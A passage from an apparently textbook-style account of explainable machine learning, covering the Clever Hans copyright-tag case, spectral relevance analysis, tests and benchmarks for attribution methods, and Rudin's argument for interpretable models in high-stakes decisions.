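Combining the three kinds of method can reveal things that none of them would easily show alone. The best-known case began when *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers trained to recognise the 20 classes of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos that researchers had long used as a benchmark for image classifiers. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the small-scale patterns in an image and applies a linear classifier to the summary.

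The network and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But in the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance was on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and these photos came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

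Editing the photos confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse.

Such shortcuts are called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Finding them by looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which searches a large collection of heatmaps for groups of similar ones.

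SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks each map to a small grid, 20 by 20 in the main experiments. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. If wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between maps i and j, and W is the table of all these strengths, the program computes the matrix

L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each map's links. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that characterise the matrix, show how many groups there are. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

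Suppose links of strength 1 join four maps into two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a link of strength 0.1 connects the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such jumps, called eigengaps, and a clustering program then assigns each map to a group. A person examines the resulting groups, often using a t-SNE plot.

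SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse photos. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other features of riding events. In the other two it was on the copyright tag, with portrait photos in one group and landscape photos in the other. Neither the photos nor the neural network's maps showed comparable groups, so clustering the photos would not have exposed the classifier's reliance on the tag.

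Decomposition located the evidence in each photo, mining found the patterns that recurred, and visualisation let a person recognise the pattern as a copyright tag. Editing photos proved that the classifier relied on the tag, but this experiment belongs to none of the three kinds of method.

The aeroplane result is stronger evidence for SpRAy than the horse result. SpRAy revealed a shortcut for aeroplanes in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. In the horse case, the researchers already knew about the tag from the 2015 heatmaps, and the Fisher vector classifier wasn't a neural network.

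The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photos by copying pixels from their edges. For aeroplanes in the sky, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. Padding the same photos with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change tested. Adding sky-blue strips to photos of other things raised that score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, but Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that it might give many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky.

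SpRAy can split one strategy into several groups. The copyright tag produced two groups, probably because it falls in a different part of the grid in portrait and landscape photos. For the same reason, SpRAy may miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image. Its groups also depend on the LRP rule, since a rule that gives misleading scores produces misleading maps.

### Current software for spectral relevance analysis

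Anders and colleagues' 2026 paper describes three open-source Python packages that together carry out SpRAy. Zennit computes the LRP maps, CoRelAy groups them, and ViRelAy displays the results.

In CoRelAy, users assemble an analysis from interchangeable steps, such as shrinking the attribution maps, measuring their similarity, clustering them and computing a t-SNE or UMAP plot. It can save each step's result, so users can change the number of clusters without repeating the earlier steps. CoRelAy also works on data other than attributions. Scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, could do much of the same work, but users would have to program the SpRAy steps and the connection to ViRelAy themselves.

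ViRelAy runs in a web browser and plots all the heatmaps in a class, coloured by cluster. Users can select points to see the corresponding photos, with or without the heatmap on top. They can also switch between clusterings and share a view as a link. Captum Insights can't show clusters or plots of a whole dataset.

Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with these packages. The maps for birds formed one fairly even cloud, while those for horses had several small groups away from the main one. The outlying groups all contained photos with slightly different versions of a copyright notice.

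They also tested the software on shortcuts they had planted. Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart. They put a 2-by-2-pixel grey square in the top left corner of half the training images of one class, then tested the networks on images where the square appeared on the other class instead. These networks always did worse than networks trained on clean images, so they had learned to use the square.

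The clusters were a less reliable sign. Anders and colleagues measured how cleanly a straight boundary could separate each network's SpRAy clusters, expecting a higher score for networks that used the square. The score rose considerably in some of the ten pairings but not consistently. A high score is a good reason to inspect a class more closely, but a network with a low score may still use a shortcut.

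## How the outputs are tested and compared

Anders and colleagues could tell when their clusters failed to reveal a shortcut because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. With an ordinary network, nobody has the right explanation to compare a heatmap against. Researchers instead test for properties that a good explanation should have, and these depend on the kind of output:

| Output | Common tests | What a good score leaves open |
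|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or other attribution | Drop in the score after removing the top-ranked inputs; stability under small changes; change after randomising the weights | Whether the sizes and signs of the contributions are right |
| Synthetic image | Activation of the unit; similarity to the activations of real images | How the unit responds to less extreme inputs |
| Rule set | Fidelity; number and length of rules; share of inputs covered | Whether the network reaches its decisions in the same way |

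These scores can't be compared directly. A rule set's fidelity measures how well its decisions match the network's on many inputs, while a heatmap's removal test measures changes in the network's score for one input. Fidelity can't be measured for the ideal loan applicant, (1,1,0), because it doesn't give a decision for anyone else. We could turn it into a rule, such as "approve only applicants like this one", but the rule's mistakes might then come from the conversion. We can, however, test all three outputs directly by asking people who have seen the explanation to predict what the network will do.

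### Removing the most important inputs

Pixel flipping tests a heatmap by changing the highest-ranked pixels first and recording how fast the network's score falls. It began with black-and-white images, where a program can simply invert a pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photos by altering small regions. A common summary is the average drop, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

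AOPC = (1/K) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the input after the k highest-ranked parts have gone, and K is the number of steps.

For the loan applicant (1,1,1), removing an input means setting it to 0. If a ranking puts income first, the score falls from 2 to 0 immediately and stays there, so the average drop is 2. If it puts the default first, followed by income and savings, the score rises to 3 before falling to 0, and the average drop is 1. The ranking that starts with income correctly gets the better test result because its average drop is larger.

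Pixel flipping uses only the order in which an attribution ranks the inputs. All the attributions calculated earlier for this applicant with a baseline of zero rank the default last, so they all get the top score of 2. Some of them give the default a contribution of zero and others give it minus half a point, and pixel flipping can't show which is right.

In the 2015 comparison, LRP did better than sensitivity heatmaps and deconvolution, an older method, on three large collections of photos. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP. The test also suits LRP's purpose better, because it removes whole regions, which is a large change, while a sensitivity heatmap shows which small changes would alter the score.

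An image with missing regions also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, whatever the removed pixels showed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the altered photos.

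The RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test retrains the network after every removal. The program computes a heatmap for each training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels, and trains five networks from scratch. Their accuracy should fall faster with a good ranking than with a random one. Across three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the same noisy maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

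Retraining solves one problem, but it means the test no longer examines the original network. Suppose a lender's records contain only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) applicants. If we replace everyone's income with a constant, a new network can learn the same decisions from savings and still be 100% accurate. ROAR's result would suggest that income was unimportant, although the original loan network refuses everyone without it. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem with redundant inputs and recommend testing at several levels of removal, but this helps only once the program has removed every copy of the information.

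ROAR also tends to favour blurrier heatmaps, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls a blurriness bias. ROAD, a variant that needs less computation, has the same bias. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, so a test that rewards blurring is measuring something besides faithfulness.

### Stability under small changes

Robustness tests change an input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. Suppose the loan network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and an applicant has I = 0.5, S = 0.49 and D = 1. The first unit's sum is −0.01, so the unit is inactive and gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0). If savings rise to 0.51, the unit becomes active and the attribution jumps to (1, 1.02, 0), although the score rises only from 0 to 0.02. Integrated gradients from zero is much more stable, giving about (0.01, 0.01, 0) after the same change.

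An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Stability is desirable if two nearly identical applicants will compare their explanations, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that printed the same heatmap for every photo would be perfectly stable, even though the heatmap would not depend on the network. And where the network's slope jumps between similar inputs, a smooth explanation would describe the slope wrongly.

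### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) left the input unchanged. They reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until nothing learned is left. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the rest alone. Another test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network on the result. Such a network can memorise its training examples, and the one tested got over 95% of them right, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If the heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

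Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The Guided Backpropagation maps showed no change however many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

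In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in one photo remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input and so preserve its shape. But the signs of the maps' values were scrambled almost immediately. Someone looking only at the brightness of a map's pixels could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

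Critics objected to the way the test measured these changes, including how it handled signs. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passed the test only when researchers kept the signs.

The similarity measure was a bigger problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps in a small area, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero, which is why pure noise scores so well on the test. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, so they get an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

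Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps highlighted the object each network needed and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. On an ordinary photo with one object in the middle, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar heatmaps are less surprising.

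Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their Smooth version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, because intact early layers can keep even faithful maps similar. Their Efficient version doesn't compare maps at all. It measures the complexity ξ of the map e from the trained network and the map ê from a fully random one, and computes the relative rise:

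(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over more bins. If a map has the scores (1, 1, 0), two scores share a bin and the entropy is 0.64. If randomising the network puts the three scores in different bins, the entropy rises to 1.10, a relative increase of 0.73.

The new versions changed the rankings considerably. The Efficient test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the best-known result from 2018. None of the ten methods was best in all four combinations of network and dataset. All ten scored poorly in absolute terms, although every method's maps changed to some degree. Random attributions usually ranked low, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower.

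Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether their results stayed the same under trivial changes and shifted under destructive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Efficient version beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but no version scored above 0.74, which is not enough to settle which of two explanation methods is better. If a map doesn't change at all under randomisation on a suitable task, that is still a good reason to distrust it, but randomisation is a poor way to rank maps that do change.

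### How often methods disagree

People who use these methods often run several and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

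The data scientists didn't mind if the numbers differed, since they knew that methods use different units. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

The other five measures also require the same rank, the same sign or both, or compare how two explanations order features that a user has chosen. In the loan network, Shapley values measured from zero, (1.5, 1, −0.5), and LIME's coefficients, (1.67, 1.33, −0.67), agree completely on all six measures. Shapley values measured from the ideal applicant, (0, 0, −1), have a different top feature, so their feature agreement with either of the other two explanations is 0 for k = 1.

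Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photos. Some of their results were:

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Same features in the same positions among the top 11 words | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photos, divided into patches | LIME and KernelSHAP, rank correlation | 0.90 |
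| Photos, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, rank correlation | 0.001 |

On the defendants' data, feature agreement scores were somewhat higher than scores on the stricter measures, partly because the lists had to overlap. The data had seven features and each list contained five, so any two lists shared at least three. Methods that chose features at random would have had an average feature agreement of about 0.71.

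In a separate study, people who work with explanations saw two at a time for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. They judged 68% of the pairs to disagree mostly or completely. In 86% of responses about resolving conflicts, they used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. That is worrying if the explanation affects a decision, because a person could pick whichever one suits them.

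Tests of faithfulness do not settle such conflicts, because the tests conflict too. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC that scores 17 heatmap methods with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. It covers photos, medical scans, 3D volumes and point clouds, with three network architectures for each type of data and 7,560 combinations in all.

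For each method, the researchers checked whether the metrics' rankings agreed more than random rankings would. For KernelSHAP and two related methods, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they agreed in only about 27% of cases. Someone who tests DeepLIFT with one or two metrics could therefore get a good or bad result depending on which they choose.

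In Klein and colleagues' comparison, Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, performed best overall. They note that no comparable study had included it. They also found that neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad substantially improved faithfulness, contrary to the ROAR results.

Metrics can agree and still be wrong. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, and they ranked Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as more complex than maps made of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues found this ranking implausible and traced it to the way all three metrics count pixels one by one, ignoring whether they are next to each other.

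### Tests with a known answer

Simulated data lets researchers check a heatmap against a known answer. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, generated artificial recordings of the brain's electrical activity, so they knew which feature of each signal distinguished the classes. Depending on the task, that feature was the timing, the frequency or the position on the scalp.

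DeepLIFT was the most accurate of twelve methods for timing and frequency, with LRP and gradient times input close behind. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM were the most accurate for position. Grad-CAM++, which refines Grad-CAM by weighting each position separately, was the least accurate for timing and among the least accurate for frequency. It also failed a test in which the researchers randomised labels or weights, because its maps barely changed. Plain gradients, the most common method in that field, failed for the same reason, although they had passed the same kind of test on photos in 2018.

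The simulation shows what distinguishes the classes, which may differ from what a network uses. In the noisiest frequency task, the networks were right 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A heatmap that misses the true frequency there could faithfully explain a network that also missed it. The results from cleaner signals, where accuracy was 98% or more, are better evidence about the methods.

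Experts can also mark where the answer should be. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, trained three convolutional networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The study compared five kinds of heatmap with pathologists' outlines of the tumour on 2,847 small images, using the same overlap measure as Network Dissection, and also ran the removal test:

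| Method | Overlap with pathologists, most accurate network | Average drop (AOPC), three networks | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists best and SHAP did best on the removal test, but the two tests measure different things. Overlap is highest when the network uses the tumour and the map shows that it does. If a network relied on a copyright tag, as the old horse classifier did, a faithful map would have almost no overlap with the object it was meant to recognise. Someone choosing a method by overlap alone might therefore reject one that would reveal this problem.

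The ranking of the top methods is also uncertain. da Silva reports that the overlap score for Grad-CAM++ did not differ significantly from the scores for SHAP or averaged LIME. But the published confidence intervals for the three don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with that result given such a large sample.

The study also found a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its maps' overlap with the outlines, and concluded that better classifiers systematically produce better-located explanations. The correlation uses 15 combinations of method and network, but these include only three networks and so only three accuracy values. Networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, and three are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of those other differences.

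LIME worked poorly on images that were entirely tumour. Covering one part made little difference because the remaining parts still showed cancer, so no part got a high weight. The same would happen with the loan network if either of two sources of income was enough on its own. The weights correctly show the effect of removing one part at a time, but a pathologist could easily take a pale map to mean that the network had found nothing.

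The overlap comparison left out images that the networks had misclassified, because the outlines provide no reference for a wrong answer. Pathologists would most want an explanation in those cases. No pathologists used the maps to make diagnoses, and da Silva says a study in which they do is necessary before anyone claims that hospitals should deploy them.

### Scoring rule sets

Rule sets are easier to test because they make predictions. But fidelity alone can mislead when one decision is much more common than the other. The loan network refuses six of the eight kinds of applicant, so the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 75%. The rule "approve if the applicant has savings" has the same fidelity, even though it finds everyone the network approves.

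Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, used eight metrics to catch such failures. Besides fidelity, they measured how many inputs the rules cover, how often the rules predict the true outcome, and whether their predictions stay the same after small changes to the input. They also measured the number of rules, the average number of conditions in each, the overlap between rules, and the share of possible decisions that at least one rule predicts. "Refuse everyone" would score badly on the last metric because it predicts only one of the two decisions.

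In one study, researchers trained neural networks on 15 datasets and extracted rules from each network with TREPAN and four other methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs. A Friedman test, which compares the methods' ranks across the datasets, did not provide enough evidence that any method was better overall. With 15 datasets, the test could have missed modest differences, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

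Some differences also come from design choices. The REFNE method never uses more than three conditions in a rule because its designers thought people couldn't understand longer ones, so it will do well on rule length whatever the network is like. A user who needs exact decisions should weight the metrics differently from one who needs a rule that fits in a letter, and an average of all eight would suit neither.

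### What people can do with an explanation

A prediction test works for any kind of explanation. Participants study some explanations and then predict the network's answers. Researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanations.

The result still depends on what people have to predict. Someone who knows the loan network's rule, "approve if the applicant has an income and savings", can predict all eight decisions. Someone who sees only the ideal applicant, (1,1,0), and expects the network to refuse everybody else gets seven right and is wrong about (1,1,1). But if the task is to predict whether removing a default would raise the score of (1,1,1), the rule doesn't help, while occlusion scores give the exact answer.

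In 2020 Hase and Bansal compared several kinds of explanation, including LIME's attributions, if-then rules and similar examples. They asked people to predict a classifier's answer to a new input, and how altering an input would change the answer. Few explanations clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions for data in tables, and an explanation based on similar examples helped them predict the effect of alterations. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it had helped them.

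*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios: finding a classifier's bias, learning its strategy for telling unfamiliar things apart, and understanding its mistakes. Each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios. Heatmaps helped people spot a bias, where knowing the location of the evidence is often enough, but did not help them understand mistakes on difficult photos. Colin and colleagues concluded that people need other kinds of information as well as better heatmaps.

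In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a simulated system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of which factors the system used. Neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation, and both made people more inclined to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

In the experiments on feature visualisation, synthetic images helped people predict what excites a unit, though less than real photos did. Together, these studies support fairly narrow uses: attributions for finding a suspicious input, rules for learning which factors count, and images or examples for recognising what a unit responds to. The studies used different tasks and networks, so we can't tell from them which kind of output is best overall.

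### Error or a different question

Two methods may disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), the default has a gradient of 0 and an occlusion score of −1. Both are correct, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the input and occlusion measures the effect of removing it.

Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found also seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but pairs that took one method from each group disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad both measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the inputs to estimate contributions.

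When two methods give conflicting explanations, researchers can check whether different settings, an error or both are responsible. They can repeat the comparison with the same output, baseline and features, and the same definition of an "absent" feature. If the conflict disappears, the settings caused it. They can also rerun each method with more samples or a different random seed. If LIME gives different results for the same question, at least one is inaccurate.

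The strongest evidence comes from turning each explanation into a prediction about the network and testing it. When LRP counted only positive contributions, it gave the default a relevance of +2/3 in the altered loan network with two cancelling units. If that means a default helps this applicant, the prediction is false, because removing the default raises the applicant's score. The +2/3 is wrong whichever question it is taken to answer, since a default never raises any applicant's score. Nobody should rely on an explanation that leads to no testable prediction, even though it can't be shown to be wrong.

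Agreement between methods needs the same scrutiny. da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of three methods highlight. In the loan network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, deep Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients all give the default a contribution of 0, so this criterion would exclude it, even though removing it changes the score by one point. The methods agree partly because they treat inactive units the same way.

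*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods disagree less, with a setting that controls how much. This might suit a company that has to give one consistent answer. But the training produces a different network, so it can't show which explanation of the original was right.

### Software

Quantus is a Python library of metrics for testing attributions, including both of Hedström and colleagues' versions of the randomisation test. A companion library, MetaQuantus, tests the metrics themselves. OpenXAI focuses on tabular data and supplies metrics, datasets, trained models and public rankings. Some of its tests use logistic regression models, whose coefficients provide a known answer against which attributions can be checked. *BEExAI* (2024) describes another open-source Python library for comparing explanation methods.

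LATEC provides all of its roughly 327,000 heatmaps and 378,000 scores publicly, so anyone can test a new metric without recomputing the maps. Since results depend so much on the metric, it is safest to choose the metrics before seeing any scores and to report the results for all of them.

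## Whether an explanation justifies a decision

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness without giving anyone a reason to accept the decision. For example, the loan network refuses applicant (1,0,0), who has an income but no savings and no past default. The lender can correctly explain that the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had savings, but the applicant can still ask why savings should matter.

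### From explanation to justification

The argument that an explanation isn't enough has three premises:

1. A justification gives reasons that count in favour of a decision under a standard its audience accepts.
2. A post-hoc explanation describes what affected the network's output.
3. What affected the output may be a bad reason under that standard, or no reason at all.

It follows that a post-hoc explanation does not justify a decision by itself.

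If the lender and the applicant accept different standards, the first premise's definition of justification implies that the refusal may be justified to one but not to the other. No explanation of the network will settle their disagreement.

If anything, the claim about post-hoc explanations gives them too much credit, because a rule mined from a network's decisions may predict what the network does without describing what affected its output.

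The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag is enough on its own to support the claim about bad reasons. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a case that did far more harm. The Dutch tax authorities used an opaque model to look for childcare benefit fraud, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities then told the families they suspected to pay the money back. If nationality affected the model's output, a faithful explanation would have included it, but dual nationality is not evidence of fraud.

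Suppose the lender that refused applicant (1,0,0) has a published policy of lending to anyone with an income and no past default. The applicant qualifies, so the refusal violates the policy, even though the lender can explain it perfectly. If the policy also required savings, the same explanation would support the refusal. Only the policy differs between the two cases, so the justification must depend on something the explanation doesn't contain.

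### Why faithful explanations may still be necessary

The usual reply is that nobody can check whether the network's reasons were good without knowing what they were. Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a past default. Applicant (1,0,1) has an income and a past default but no savings. The network gives this applicant a score of 0 and refuses, as the policy requires. The lender can justify the refusal by citing the policy and the applicant's record, without looking inside the network.

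But the network didn't refuse because of the default. Without the default, the applicant would have scored 1 and still been refused, while having savings would have raised the score to 2 and secured the loan despite the default. The refusal was right under the policy, but the network reached it for a different reason, and it will approve any applicant who has a default, an income and savings.

The reply therefore succeeds for standards that concern the reasons for a decision, such as a ban on using someone's ethnicity. A lender can violate that ban even when it refuses people it could have refused for other reasons. The reply is weaker for standards that concern only results. If the policy only forbids loans to people with past defaults, this refusal complies with it, whatever happened inside the network.

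Even where the grounds for a decision matter, an auditor can find them without an explanation method. Running the network on (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) would reveal everything in the example. Prajescu and Confalonieri call the first result a semi-factual explanation, which shows that the outcome would have been the same even if a particular fact had been different. The second is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have led to a different outcome. An auditor needs accurate information about how decisions depend on the inputs, whether it comes from an explanation method or from direct tests.

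### What each kind of output can support

Decomposition is most useful to developers, who can look for an input that contributes more than it should and then trace that contribution to a unit. An auditor can check whether a forbidden input contributed, but a contribution of 0 doesn't prove that the network is fair, since a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. The person affected can learn why they lost points. Compared with the ideal applicant, applicant (1,0,0) lost two points for missing savings and none for anything else.

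To justify the decision with that explanation, the lender must also argue that the ideal applicant is a fair comparison, that savings are a legitimate ground for lending, and that two points is a reasonable penalty. The last claim requires evidence about who repays loans, which decomposing the network cannot provide.

**Visualisation** also helps developers, mainly by revealing things that shouldn't be there, such as a copyright tag. A suspicious picture gives an auditor something to test. Visualisation is less useful to the person affected by a decision, because it rarely shows how the network used what it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photo of a Siberian husky. The heatmap of evidence for "husky" looked much the same as the one for "transverse flute", so neither could explain why the network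 chose one label over the other.

A picture can help justify a decision only if we also assume that the network used the highlighted evidence properly. Using an ideal input to justify a decision also requires assuming that differences from that input explain the decision. Applicant (1,0,1) differs from the ideal applicant in both savings and the default, but changing savings alone would have been enough to get the loan.

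**Mining** produces the output most like a justification, because it produces rules and lending policies are usually rules too. Developers can compare a mined rule, such as "approve if the applicant has an income and savings", with what they meant to build. An auditor can compare it with the lender's policy, and a refused applicant can see which condition they failed.

The lender still has to show that the rule gives the network's answer in this case and that the rule is legitimate. If the standard concerns the grounds of the decision, the rule must also use the same grounds as the network. Rudin shows how a rule can fail this requirement, using the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a substitute rule based on race could predict such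 a model's answers fairly well while misrepresenting how it works. Rudin suggests calling such rules summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues more broadly that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that if a substitute model used as an explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in.

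The mined rule for the loan network supports Rudin's argument. The rule is simple and matches all eight decisions, so a lender that needs only the decisions could use it instead of the network. The dilemma has less force against attributions, because an occlusion score can give the exact effect of removing one input without being a copy of the network.

Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or number of past arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for an opaque model with an explanation. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and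 won a prize, and Rudin reports that the two approaches performed equally well.

The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had similar error rates to a list of three rules that an algorithm had learned. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
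- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect simple models to do well elsewhere. Many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same dataset. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can read. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a good interpretable model exists for a particular task or that anyone can find it.

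Building interpretable models takes expertise and can involve very hard optimisation problems, but Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake could keep someone in prison. Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming their models. Rudin replies that in a well-designed credit score, the actions that raise the score should also make a person more creditworthy. But secrecy does help companies make money, and Rudin sees no way to overcome that obstacle except through policy.

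The strongest objection to Rudin's argument is its limited scope, since the evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful inputs. For photos, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, and these are nearly as accurate as the original networks. But Rudin offers no such substitute for a large language model. And as Lipton warns, even a readable type of model can be too large for a person to follow.

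Being able to read a model doesn't justify its decisions either. Anyone who reads the three-rule list can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no criminal record. That makes the rule easy to challenge, an advantage over COMPAS, but a judge would still need a reason to treat age and sex as grounds for keeping someone in jail.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend because it would show what an opaque model gains in accuracy and would not require regulators to decide in advance which models count as interpretable.

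An interpretable model for loan refusals doesn't have to be short. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of many conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts. The lender needs to show a refused applicant only one condition that applied to them. In the loan network, the equivalent rule is "refuse if there is no income or no savings", and the lender would need to show applicant (1,0,0) only the "no savings" condition.

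### When the explainer has something to hide

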